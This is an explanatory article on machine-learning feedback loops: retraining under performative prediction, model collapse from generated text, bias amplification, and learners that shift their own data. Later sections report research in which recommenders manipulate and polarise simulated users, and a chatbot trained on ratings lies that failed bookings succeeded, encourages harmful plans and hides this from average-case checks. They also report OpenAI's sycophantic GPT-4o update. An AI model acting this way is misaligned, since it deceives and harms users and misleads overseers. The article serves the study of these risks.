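Retraining leaves a prediction unchanged if it equals s/(1 + δ − β). Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by β/(1 + δ), so predictions converge to it if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ makes them converge however strong the influence β is.

| Influence β | Penalty δ | Distance from the balance point, multiplied at each retraining by | Where predictions settle |
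|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Twice the signal |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Nowhere, as they grow without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 3.3 times the signal |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.35 | About 0.45 times the signal |

With an influence of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the forecast for a video worth 10 minutes rises from 10 to 14.7, 18.4 and 21.4, and eventually settles at 33.3. People then watch for 50 minutes on average, so the forecast is a third too low. The penalty makes retraining settle by keeping every prediction below the outcome, and the resulting model is not performatively stable for the original squared error.

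The direction of the signal, meaning the ratios between different cases, survives. Suppose one video is worth 10 minutes but starts with a forecast of 80, and another is worth 20 minutes but starts with a forecast of 10. With an influence of 1.2 and no penalty, both forecasts grow forever and the worse video stays ahead. With a penalty of 0.5, the better video overtakes it at the sixth retraining, and the forecasts settle at 33.3 and 66.7. Instead of using a penalty, a platform can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt also proved that this recovers the direction of the signal for any positive influence, unless the starting predictions point in exactly the opposite direction.

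Convergence can be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, and concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. In the linear model with no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly updates.

The result also depends on influence being equally strong for every case. If the video worth 10 minutes has an influence of 1.2 and the one worth 20 minutes has an influence of only 0.2, a penalty of 0.5 leads to forecasts of 33.3 and 15.4, so promotion reverses their order. In this example, any penalty above 1.2 restores the correct order, because a heavy penalty shrinks the feedback more than the signal. The forecasts would then be poor estimates of viewing time but still good enough for ranking.

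A more serious objection is that influence on a platform may depend on an item's rank rather than on the size of its prediction. Suppose people would watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 11, and the top place in the list adds 5 minutes to either. If the worse video starts at the top, people watch it for 15 minutes and the other for 11. A penalty divides both forecasts by the same number, so the order never changes. Hardt extends the theorem to some nonlinear responses, but only where the best new prediction is still a linear function of the old one. A fixed bonus for the top place breaks that condition, so a video that starts there by luck can stay there indefinitely.

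In the linear model, a developer can measure the influence from only two retrainings. The forecasts of 10, 14.7 and 18.4 minutes rise by 4.67 and then by 3.73. The second rise is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1 + δ, which is 1.5 here, gives the influence of 1.2. The developer can then calculate the signal of 10. This would be a simple way to estimate what people would do without the model's influence, but it works only if nothing else changes between the three models. Outside changes can easily be larger than a model's effect, as they were on Bing.

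### Patrols and loans under the theorem

Hardt's theorem is consistent with the urn model because the two describe software that estimates different things. Hardt assumes that the model estimates the average outcome for each kind of case. Deploying the model may then change how often each kind appears, even drastically, without changing the best estimate for any of them. The urn counts incidents without dividing them by the number of patrols, so a district that gets more visits appears to have more crime. Patrols therefore increasingly concentrate in some districts, even though each district's crime rate is stable.

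If the police divided discoveries by patrol days, they would estimate 11% for one district and 10% for the other however they split the patrols, as long as both districts kept getting some. A forecast doesn't change the chance of a discovery per visit in that model, so β is zero and one retraining with enough data would give the right rates. The importance weighting that Ensign and colleagues proposed works for the same reason. Deterrence would make β negative, because a higher forecast would bring more patrols, which would leave fewer crimes for each patrol to find.

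The theorem also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which is false if the software always sends officers to the top-ranked district.

Lenders fail the same test for a different reason: they estimate repayment for each kind of applicant, but lack outcomes for the ones they reject. Retraining can therefore go badly wrong even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour, as in the example by Valdrighi and colleagues. Approving some applicants at random restores the missing condition, although the theorem assumes the lender has unlimited data.

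A hospital may see every patient's outcome and still lack the evidence it needs, because it sees each outcome only under the treatment the patient received. The cancer hospital's estimate of six-month survival for patients with fast-growing tumours will stay at 20% for as long as the hospital withholds radiotherapy, however precise the estimate is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing the decision as well as the prediction. In their preferred design, a hospital gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

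## Generative models trained on generated data

A generative model, which produces text or images, can create training examples for later models. Someone publishes a page that a chatbot wrote, a crawler copies it, and a developer trains the next model on the copy. A credit model can influence which repayments a lender sees and how likely they are, but a borrower still has to repay or default to produce the data. The generative loop can also form without the model making a decision about a person. It is partly what Sculley and colleagues called a hidden loop, because one company's output ends up in its competitors' training data.

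Developers get much of this text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies part of the public web about once a month. They filter the archive before training on it, but the filters miss some unwanted pages. For example, some website owners generate endless pages of nonsense to trap crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one of these pages in FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, and estimated that FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of such pages. A chatbot's fluent article is probably much harder to filter out than nonsense. Developers can instead mark their own models' output. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), Google's researchers did this with machine translations so that their translation model would not learn from them.

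### A distribution refitted to its own samples

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training set. In early collapse, the models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their distribution looks little like the original and often has much lower variance.

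The simplest example needs no neural network. Take a normal distribution with variance 1, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit again, and so on. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is on average 1% too low:

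expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/100)^t.

After 100 generations, the average variance across runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. Most runs end below that average because a few that retain much more variance raise it. By a standard approximation, half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance from 100 samples removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 generations, the variance in a typical run has fallen to about 36% of its starting value, while a minority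 of runs with much larger variance keep the average at 1.

The speed of collapse depends on the sample size. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also simulates 100 samples per generation, but a developer has far more data. With a million samples per generation, 100 generations of maximum likelihood fitting would remove only 0.01% of the expected variance.

Rare cases are more likely to disappear. Suppose each generation consists of 1,000 documents sampled from a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A topic that makes up 1% of the documents has a 0.004% chance of being absent from the next generation. For a topic that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 37%, and for one that makes up 0.01%, it is 90%. Once a topic is absent, it can never return, because the next model gives it a probability of zero. Eventually only one topic is left, and each topic's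 chance of being that one equals its original share. This does not happen in a Pólya urn, because the old balls stay in the urn and each new one changes the proportions less.

Real language models give some probability to sentences they have never seen, rather than simply copying frequencies, so they may recover a fact lost from the training data or invent a false one. Shumailov and colleagues therefore consider two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be too simple for its data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

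### Language models trained on their predecessors

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

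The later models produced less varied text, with more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. They also made new errors, producing some text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling the perplexity.

The experiment was an extreme case. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording even before retraining.

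Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers seldom throw old data away. They trained successive generations of small language models on a collection of children's stories, either replacing the stories with generated ones each time or adding generated ones to the collection. Replacing the data made every model worse at predicting the original stories, while adding to it left the models as good as before or slightly better. The larger amount of data only partly explained this difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely generated dataset still deteriorated, though more slowly.

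They also proved a result for linear regression. In this model the inputs stay the same, and each generation produces new outcomes for them, with fresh random noise. If the first model's expected error is E, then

error after n generations, replacing the data = E × n

error after n generations, keeping all of it = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because generation i contributes only a fraction 1/i of the data at the time. This scales the effect of its noise by 1/i, and therefore its contribution to the squared error by 1/i².

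| Training data in each generation | Error after 10 generations, as a multiple of E | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output only, in growing amounts | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all of it real | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last row follows from the same model. Keeping the original data prevents a runaway, but adding 99 batches of generated data still leaves the model somewhat worse than the single real batch did. Adding 99 real batches instead would have cut its error to a hundredth.

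Accumulation also did not work equally well for every kind of data. With a type of image model trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose from one generation to the next, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces continued to vary by gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also warn that researchers use "model collapse" in at least four senses, including an error that grows without limit and a collapse to one or a few typical outputs. A model with a bounded error avoids the first of these but can still lose details from its training data.

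### When a bias grows

Taori and Hashimoto asked a narrower question: if a model exaggerates some pattern in its training data, how far can the loop carry the exaggeration? In their set-up, the training data grows each round by m examples that people labelled and k that the current model labelled. Suppose a model's output never exceeds the bias in its training data by more than δ. They proved that the total increase in bias then stays below

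δ × (m + k)/m.

If δ is 2 percentage points and the model labels 80% of new examples, the limit is 10 points. At that level, the model's labels are 10 points too high and people's labels are correct, so the new data is 8 points too high on average. The model adds another 2, which brings the error back to 10. Without any human labels, there is no limit.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. For example, two-thirds of the women photographed in hospital uniform might be nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the likelier label will call every one of them a nurse. If it labels 80% of new photographs, the share of nurses in the data will climb from 67% towards 93%. A model that instead picks labels at random in proportion to their probability will call two-thirds of them nurses, and the share will stay at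 67%. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the rates in their data.

Their experiments mostly bear this out. An image classifier with a small δ started from data in which half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. A model that described people's activities was much less stable. For a group of activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first version already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds this had risen to 97%, or 95% when people labelled half the new pictures. For activities with more men than women, the share of "male" answers rose.

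For text, they compared beam search with random sampling from the more probable words. They counted quotation marks, because repetitive output tended to contain many of them. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 under sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search, which exceeded the formula's limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, so a later model could exceed it. This supports the suspicion that beam search caused part of the decline in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

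The dog classifier also became more accurate overall as its dataset grew, even while its bias increased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the bias.

### A steady supply of human text

Hardt treats language-model training as another case of the linear retraining update, with human text as the fixed signal. Suppose a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. The error in the model's probability for any next word then follows

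next error = λ × current error.

Suppose people use a certain word 40% of the time in some context and a model uses it 20% of the time. If each new model is trained on 90% text generated by the previous model and 10% fresh human text, the rate rises to 22%, then 23.8%, and eventually toward 40%. The fresh share can shrink over time if it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently.

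Without fresh text, the model in this theorem stays the same instead of collapsing, because the theorem assumes unlimited data in each round, which removes the sampling error that shrinks the normal distribution. The model's errors about a subject that people have stopped writing about would still go uncorrected.

Keeping old data is a drawback in Hardt's second result but a benefit in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work because the two start with different pools. Gerstgrasser and colleagues begin with clean data, which keeps later models from drifting, while Hardt allows the first pool to be wrong, and that error takes a long time to dilute. If developers add to one growing pool and 10% of each addition is human text, halving the remaining error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Together the results favour keeping text from before chatbots and selecting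 later text more carefully.

In Hardt's model, any constant share of fresh human text is enough for a collapsed generative model to recover. This qualifies the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that a collapsed model can hardly ever recover, which is plausible if the model has only generated data to learn from.

### How much generated text is on the web

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. In samples from earlier in 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed such signs, compared with only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

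The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because, according to the Pew Research Center, only 10–15% of pages carry a date and those pages are not a random sample. But The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that a study of newly published websites in the Internet Archive also found about 35% by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite counted only articles and lists, and estimated that about half were mainly AI-generated. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that this share has hardly changed since early 2025.

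Even a mixture with 50% generated text is far from Shumailov and colleagues' first experiment, in which generated data fully replaced the original data. In Hardt's formula, such a mixture halves the error every round. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, it at most doubles the exaggeration a single model introduces. Generated pages may also make up a different share of training data than of the web, because their share in training depends on how developers weight the text, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out.

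Doubling matters more if δ is large, and δ may be large for style. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as common on newly published pages between early 2023 and early 2026, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. The next models will train on some of these pages. Chatbots use em dashes and such phrases more than people do, so they are not calibrated samplers of human writing, and tuning them on user approval may take them further from it.

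Languages with little text online are more exposed. If a language has 20,000 pages written by people, adding 80,000 machine-translated pages makes four-fifths of its text generated, while the same number would be a tiny share of English text. Wikipedia is an obvious way for such pages to reach training data. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted paid contributors whose AI translations had swapped sources and added unsupported sentences. English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026 but still permits AI-assisted translation, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*. Neither report traces these errors into a later model or measures how much of any small Wikipedia edition is machine-translated.

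Some researchers deliberately translate text to use as training data. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus in ten languages, including Swahili and Welsh, made by translating good English pages sentence by sentence. Its premise is that imperfect translations preserve enough of the original to be useful where little other text exists. The translations add knowledge from outside the language, which a model trained on its own output never gets, but they would also contain any systematic grammatical errors the translator makes.

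### Why models have kept improving

Language models have become much more capable since 2022, even as the share of generated text on the web grew and developers began deliberately training on synthetic data. This is strong evidence against a rapid general collapse. It is weaker evidence that generated text does no harm, because developers also used more computing power and better methods, and the resulting gains could have hidden the harm.

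Synthetic data generated deliberately for training also differs from text that a crawler happens to pick up. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, and a developer runs every answer and trains the next model only on those that work. This check adds information that the first model lacked, whereas the loop in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment added none.

Data from a stronger model can also help train a weaker one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their original data, and very small models trained on these stories can write simple, coherent English. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study of simple networks, reports that successive generations of learners settled on a more structured dataset instead of degrading.

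Counts of AI-generated web pages indicate how much generated text later models are likely to encounter, but they don't measure how that text affects the models. To measure the effect, a developer could train two models on the same crawl, but replace the suspected AI pages with an equal amount of human text for one of them. The developer would have to test both models on obscure subjects and small languages, because early collapse would appear there first and might barely change an average score.

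## Learners with an incentive to change their own data

In the loops described so far, a model changes its later training data as a side effect. Some of those changes could also raise the model's score, and training might then favour models that cause them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because the model improves or because its users become easier to predict.

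Suppose a reader clicks on sport 60% of the time and on politics 40% of the time. A recommender that predicts sport every time will be right 60% of the time. If a month of seeing mostly sport moves her to 90% sport, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time, although the recommender hasn't changed. An engineer who looks only at accuracy can't tell whether the reader changed or the model improved.

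Krueger and colleagues regard the second route as cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it. A performance measure specifies the result engineers want but not the acceptable means of getting it. Krueger and colleagues argue that the choice of learning algorithm partly determines which means a model uses.

### What counts as an incentive

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), earlier called self-induced distributional shift, is a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its data. The change can be a covariate shift, as when a news site drives moderate readers away, or a concept shift, as when repeated exposure to a false story makes people more likely to believe it.

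Some systems are meant to cause auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues worry about learners that use ADS to raise their scores when their designers did not intend them to.

In their terms, a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance. The word describes the training set-up and does not imply that the model wants anything.

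| An incentive is | When | Example: a recommender that predicts sport fans best |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve performance | Turning readers into sport fans would raise accuracy. |
| Hidden | The learning algorithm would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Training corrects only the error on each click, so the later gain never affects the model. |
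| Revealed | The algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training | Engineers add a step that keeps whichever version is most accurate after a month. |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The recommender shows extra sport, and readers become easier to predict. |

Engineers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, they keep test data out of training because a model could raise its score by memorising the answers. But a hidden incentive still exists, and a change to the training process that looks harmless can reveal it.

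Hiding a recommender's incentive to change users' interests doesn't stop it from changing them. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a recommender that only serves current favourites still pushes a user's interests towards extremes. Hiding the incentive also doesn't create an incentive to keep people's interests fixed. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

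### The argument and where it could fail

The argument that training can favour ADS has three premises:

1. A learner's predictions affect the data it receives later.
2. Some of the data it could bring about are easier to predict than the rest.
3. Something in the training process selects for performance over time, beyond the current prediction.

If all three hold, training can favour learners that shift their data towards the easier kind.

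Recommendations affect what people watch next, though the effects may be small. Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. But a recommender judged on clicks could score better without changing anyone's attitudes, if viewing habits changed or if users whom it predicts badly left.

Some audiences may also be easier to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. But strengthening a preference does not always increase engagement. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study by Facebook researchers, proposed ways to stop a recommender from amplifying users' preferences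 for problematic content. In a large experiment on a live system, these measures improved engagement, so the platform had no incentive to amplify those preferences, at least by the metrics in that test.

The incentive also depends on the performance measure. A company that maximises total clicks rather than average accuracy has less to gain from driving people away, though it may still gain from changing those who stay.

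The premise about selection over time is the most doubtful, because engineers have traditionally trained recommenders on immediate loss. Each update reduces the error on past clicks and does not depend on how today's recommendation will affect next month's clicks, so training does not reward the learner for making its users more predictable. A learner that optimises only its immediate loss or reward is called myopic.

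Even if the training algorithm doesn't reward a model for changing its users, later stages of development can, because engineers also tune settings, compare versions in A/B tests and keep the winner. Suppose version A predicts 62% of clicks correctly throughout a two-month test, while version B starts at 60% but reaches 70% because it has made its users more predictable. Neither version's training takes the later gain into account, but an engineer who compares their final accuracy will choose B, perhaps without knowing why it won.

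Some platforms also optimise directly for the long term using reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies that have led this work.

A/B tests are a weak form of selection, though, because engineers usually compare only a few versions and a two-week test will miss a change that takes a year. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that a version running on a small share of traffic does not produce the same mix of users and content as a full launch would. A version can score better in a test by changing the people in its own group, but the test will mostly miss any gain that depends on changing what creators make or what everyone else watches.

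A model may not act on an incentive even when its training reveals it. Learning which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, or the model may have easier ways to become more accurate. If researchers look for the behaviour in a large system and don't find it, they can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the model had too little training. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

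### Two small tests of myopia

In one test, a learner predicts two numbers in each round. Both have an average of zero, so predicting zero for each is best in the current round. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally varies too, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first is exactly zero in the next round.

Suppose the first number normally also has a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero then has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and zero on the first, so its total error is lower even though it predicts the second number less accurately.

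Ordinary training does not find this strategy. If p is the prediction for the second number, the average squared error on that number is 1 + p², so each update moves p towards zero. The benefit appears only in the next round's error on the first number, which the update for p does not include.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
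|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2. The researchers set the learner to value only its current reward, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

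Myopic learners trained with simple gradient-based methods passed both tests almost every time. The results changed when the researchers added meta-learning, in which an outer learning process adjusts an inner one. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, warned that this combination could create a hidden incentive to shift the data.

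Their main example of an outer process was population-based training, a method for tuning models that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies whole models as well as their settings, it can directly spread any behaviour that scores well.

The researchers ran the prisoner's dilemma with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Cooperation was more common when populations were larger and copying was more frequent. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance and does unusually well, and frequent copying gives that learner more opportunities to spread. Learners often failed the two-number test as well. The inner training method and the reward had stayed the same.

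### How a short-sighted method can select for the future

Longer-term selection explains part of this result. When the researchers used a different outer process, which maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, learners cooperated only if that number was greater than one.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every round and scored them on that round alone, so that nothing in the process added up later rewards. Krueger and colleagues think it favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to start from a better position.

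For example, suppose five learners have all been cooperating and earn 0 each, and then one starts to defect. It earns 1/2, so the outer process replaces one of the others with a copy of it. The copy also earns 1/2 in its first round, because the last move in its own game was cooperation, but the original now earns −1/2. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the outer process begins to replace the defectors.

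The same kind of correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer process. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the reward for each action from experience and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this version, the estimates covered only the current reward, and the learner took a random action 10% of the time.

If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating an average of −0.5, so the learner would correctly prefer to defect. If the learner instead repeats its previous move 90% of the time, most of its defections follow defections, and the average reward for defecting falls to −0.4. Most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation, and the average for cooperating rises to −0.1. Cooperating now looks better, although defecting would earn more after either previous move.

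In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It did so in ten of a larger set of 30 runs that included these five. The behaviour lasted in runs of 50,000 steps, but it depended on a hand-picked start. The researchers set the previous move to cooperation and gave the learner one artificial memory of being punished for defecting twice in a row. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the value of future rewards to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is not evidence that Q-learning usually fails.

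### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender chooses an article for the top position. The user then clicks on an article according to her interests. Two rules produce ADS:

- Users of her type become more or less likely to visit, depending on their interest in the top article.
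- Their interest in that type of article rises, and the simulation rescales their other interests to compensate.

The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using 20 learners in each trial and matching the random numbers between the two sets. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, a site's audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

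The shift alone is little evidence of an incentive, because the researchers wrote the rules that caused it. The evidence comes from comparing equally accurate recommenders. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training shifted their users more than the others did. Below 60%, they shifted them less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, since accuracy is partly a result of the shift. A site with one type of user left is easy to predict for, so recommenders with equal accuracy can still differ in skill. The pattern held only when the site started with a roughly even mix of users and the mix could change faster than individual interests.

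The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner changes its environment, another benefits. It worked well in both small tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Later studies replaced population-based training with reinforcement learning, whose stated objective is long-term reward. This makes the incentive to change users visible unless the designers take steps to hide it.

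Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users started with similar preferences and gradually adapted to the content they expected to see. Users chose less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximised engagement at each step, with one that maximised total engagement over time and another that did the same but with a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

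They scored each recommender's content against three sets of preferences: those users had developed by then, those users had initially, and those users would have developed if a recommender had shown them random content.

| Recommender | Score under current preferences | Score under initial preferences | Score under preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
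| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by shifting its simulated users toward content that would not originally have interested them. The myopic recommender shifted them less in the same direction, which fits the view that a learner can shift people without any incentive to do so. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

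Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real platform has them. The penalty also requires a platform to estimate how each user's preferences would have developed without the recommender. In the simulation, a model trained on past choices made these estimates well enough for the penalty to work, but real preferences are harder to estimate and nobody can check them directly.

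*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if changing a user's opinions would increase the recommender's reward. It is "exploited" if the recommender makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people. This comparison distinguishes a strategy of influencing users from influence that is only a side effect.

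In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan.

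The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first tested a user's leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing articles to left-wing users and mostly left-wing articles to right-wing users, even though few of them clicked. In the second half it switched to articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. Centrists could not be polarised under the simulation's rules, and the recommender showed them centrist articles.

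This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing her eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones reduces her expected clicks by 2.4. If seeing them raises her click rate for left-wing articles to 75%, the next 15 left-wing articles bring an expected 5.25 extra clicks.

This recommender also changed its simulated users. A simple alternative earned almost as much reward by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with the source that had done best. Repeated training runs still produced the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a warning that training can settle on a harmful strategy even when a safer one would do about as well. They also concede that their simulation is highly abstract and provides little evidence of how tampering would appear on a real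 platform.

### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot can influence its ratings more directly than a recommender can, because it writes the content and responds to what each user says. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones.

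They used four kinds of conversation, and only one of them rewarded the chatbot for changing what users did:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. It pleased users whose minds were already made up.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. This too was only a way of pleasing them.
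- **Booking:** A tool failed while the chatbot was booking a trip, and it learned to claim success or to talk users out of travelling. It mainly deceived them about what had happened, although discouraging a trip also influenced their plans.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

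The advice task comes closest to ADS as a means. In the simulation, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could get better ratings by first changing a user's behaviour. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. Each conversation also lasted only two turns, and the researchers wrote the opening situations in advance, so users the chatbot had influenced did not return in later rounds.

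In the therapy task, the researchers also trained the chatbot with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. An operator who checked only average behaviour could miss the problem.

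Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up to 75% of it. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to become more effective with longer planning horizons, as Krueger and colleagues' argument implies. But when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to weak training methods, so the experiment does not show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

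### Evidence from chatbots in use

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

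Most of OpenAI's tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, released the update on 24 and 25 April, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

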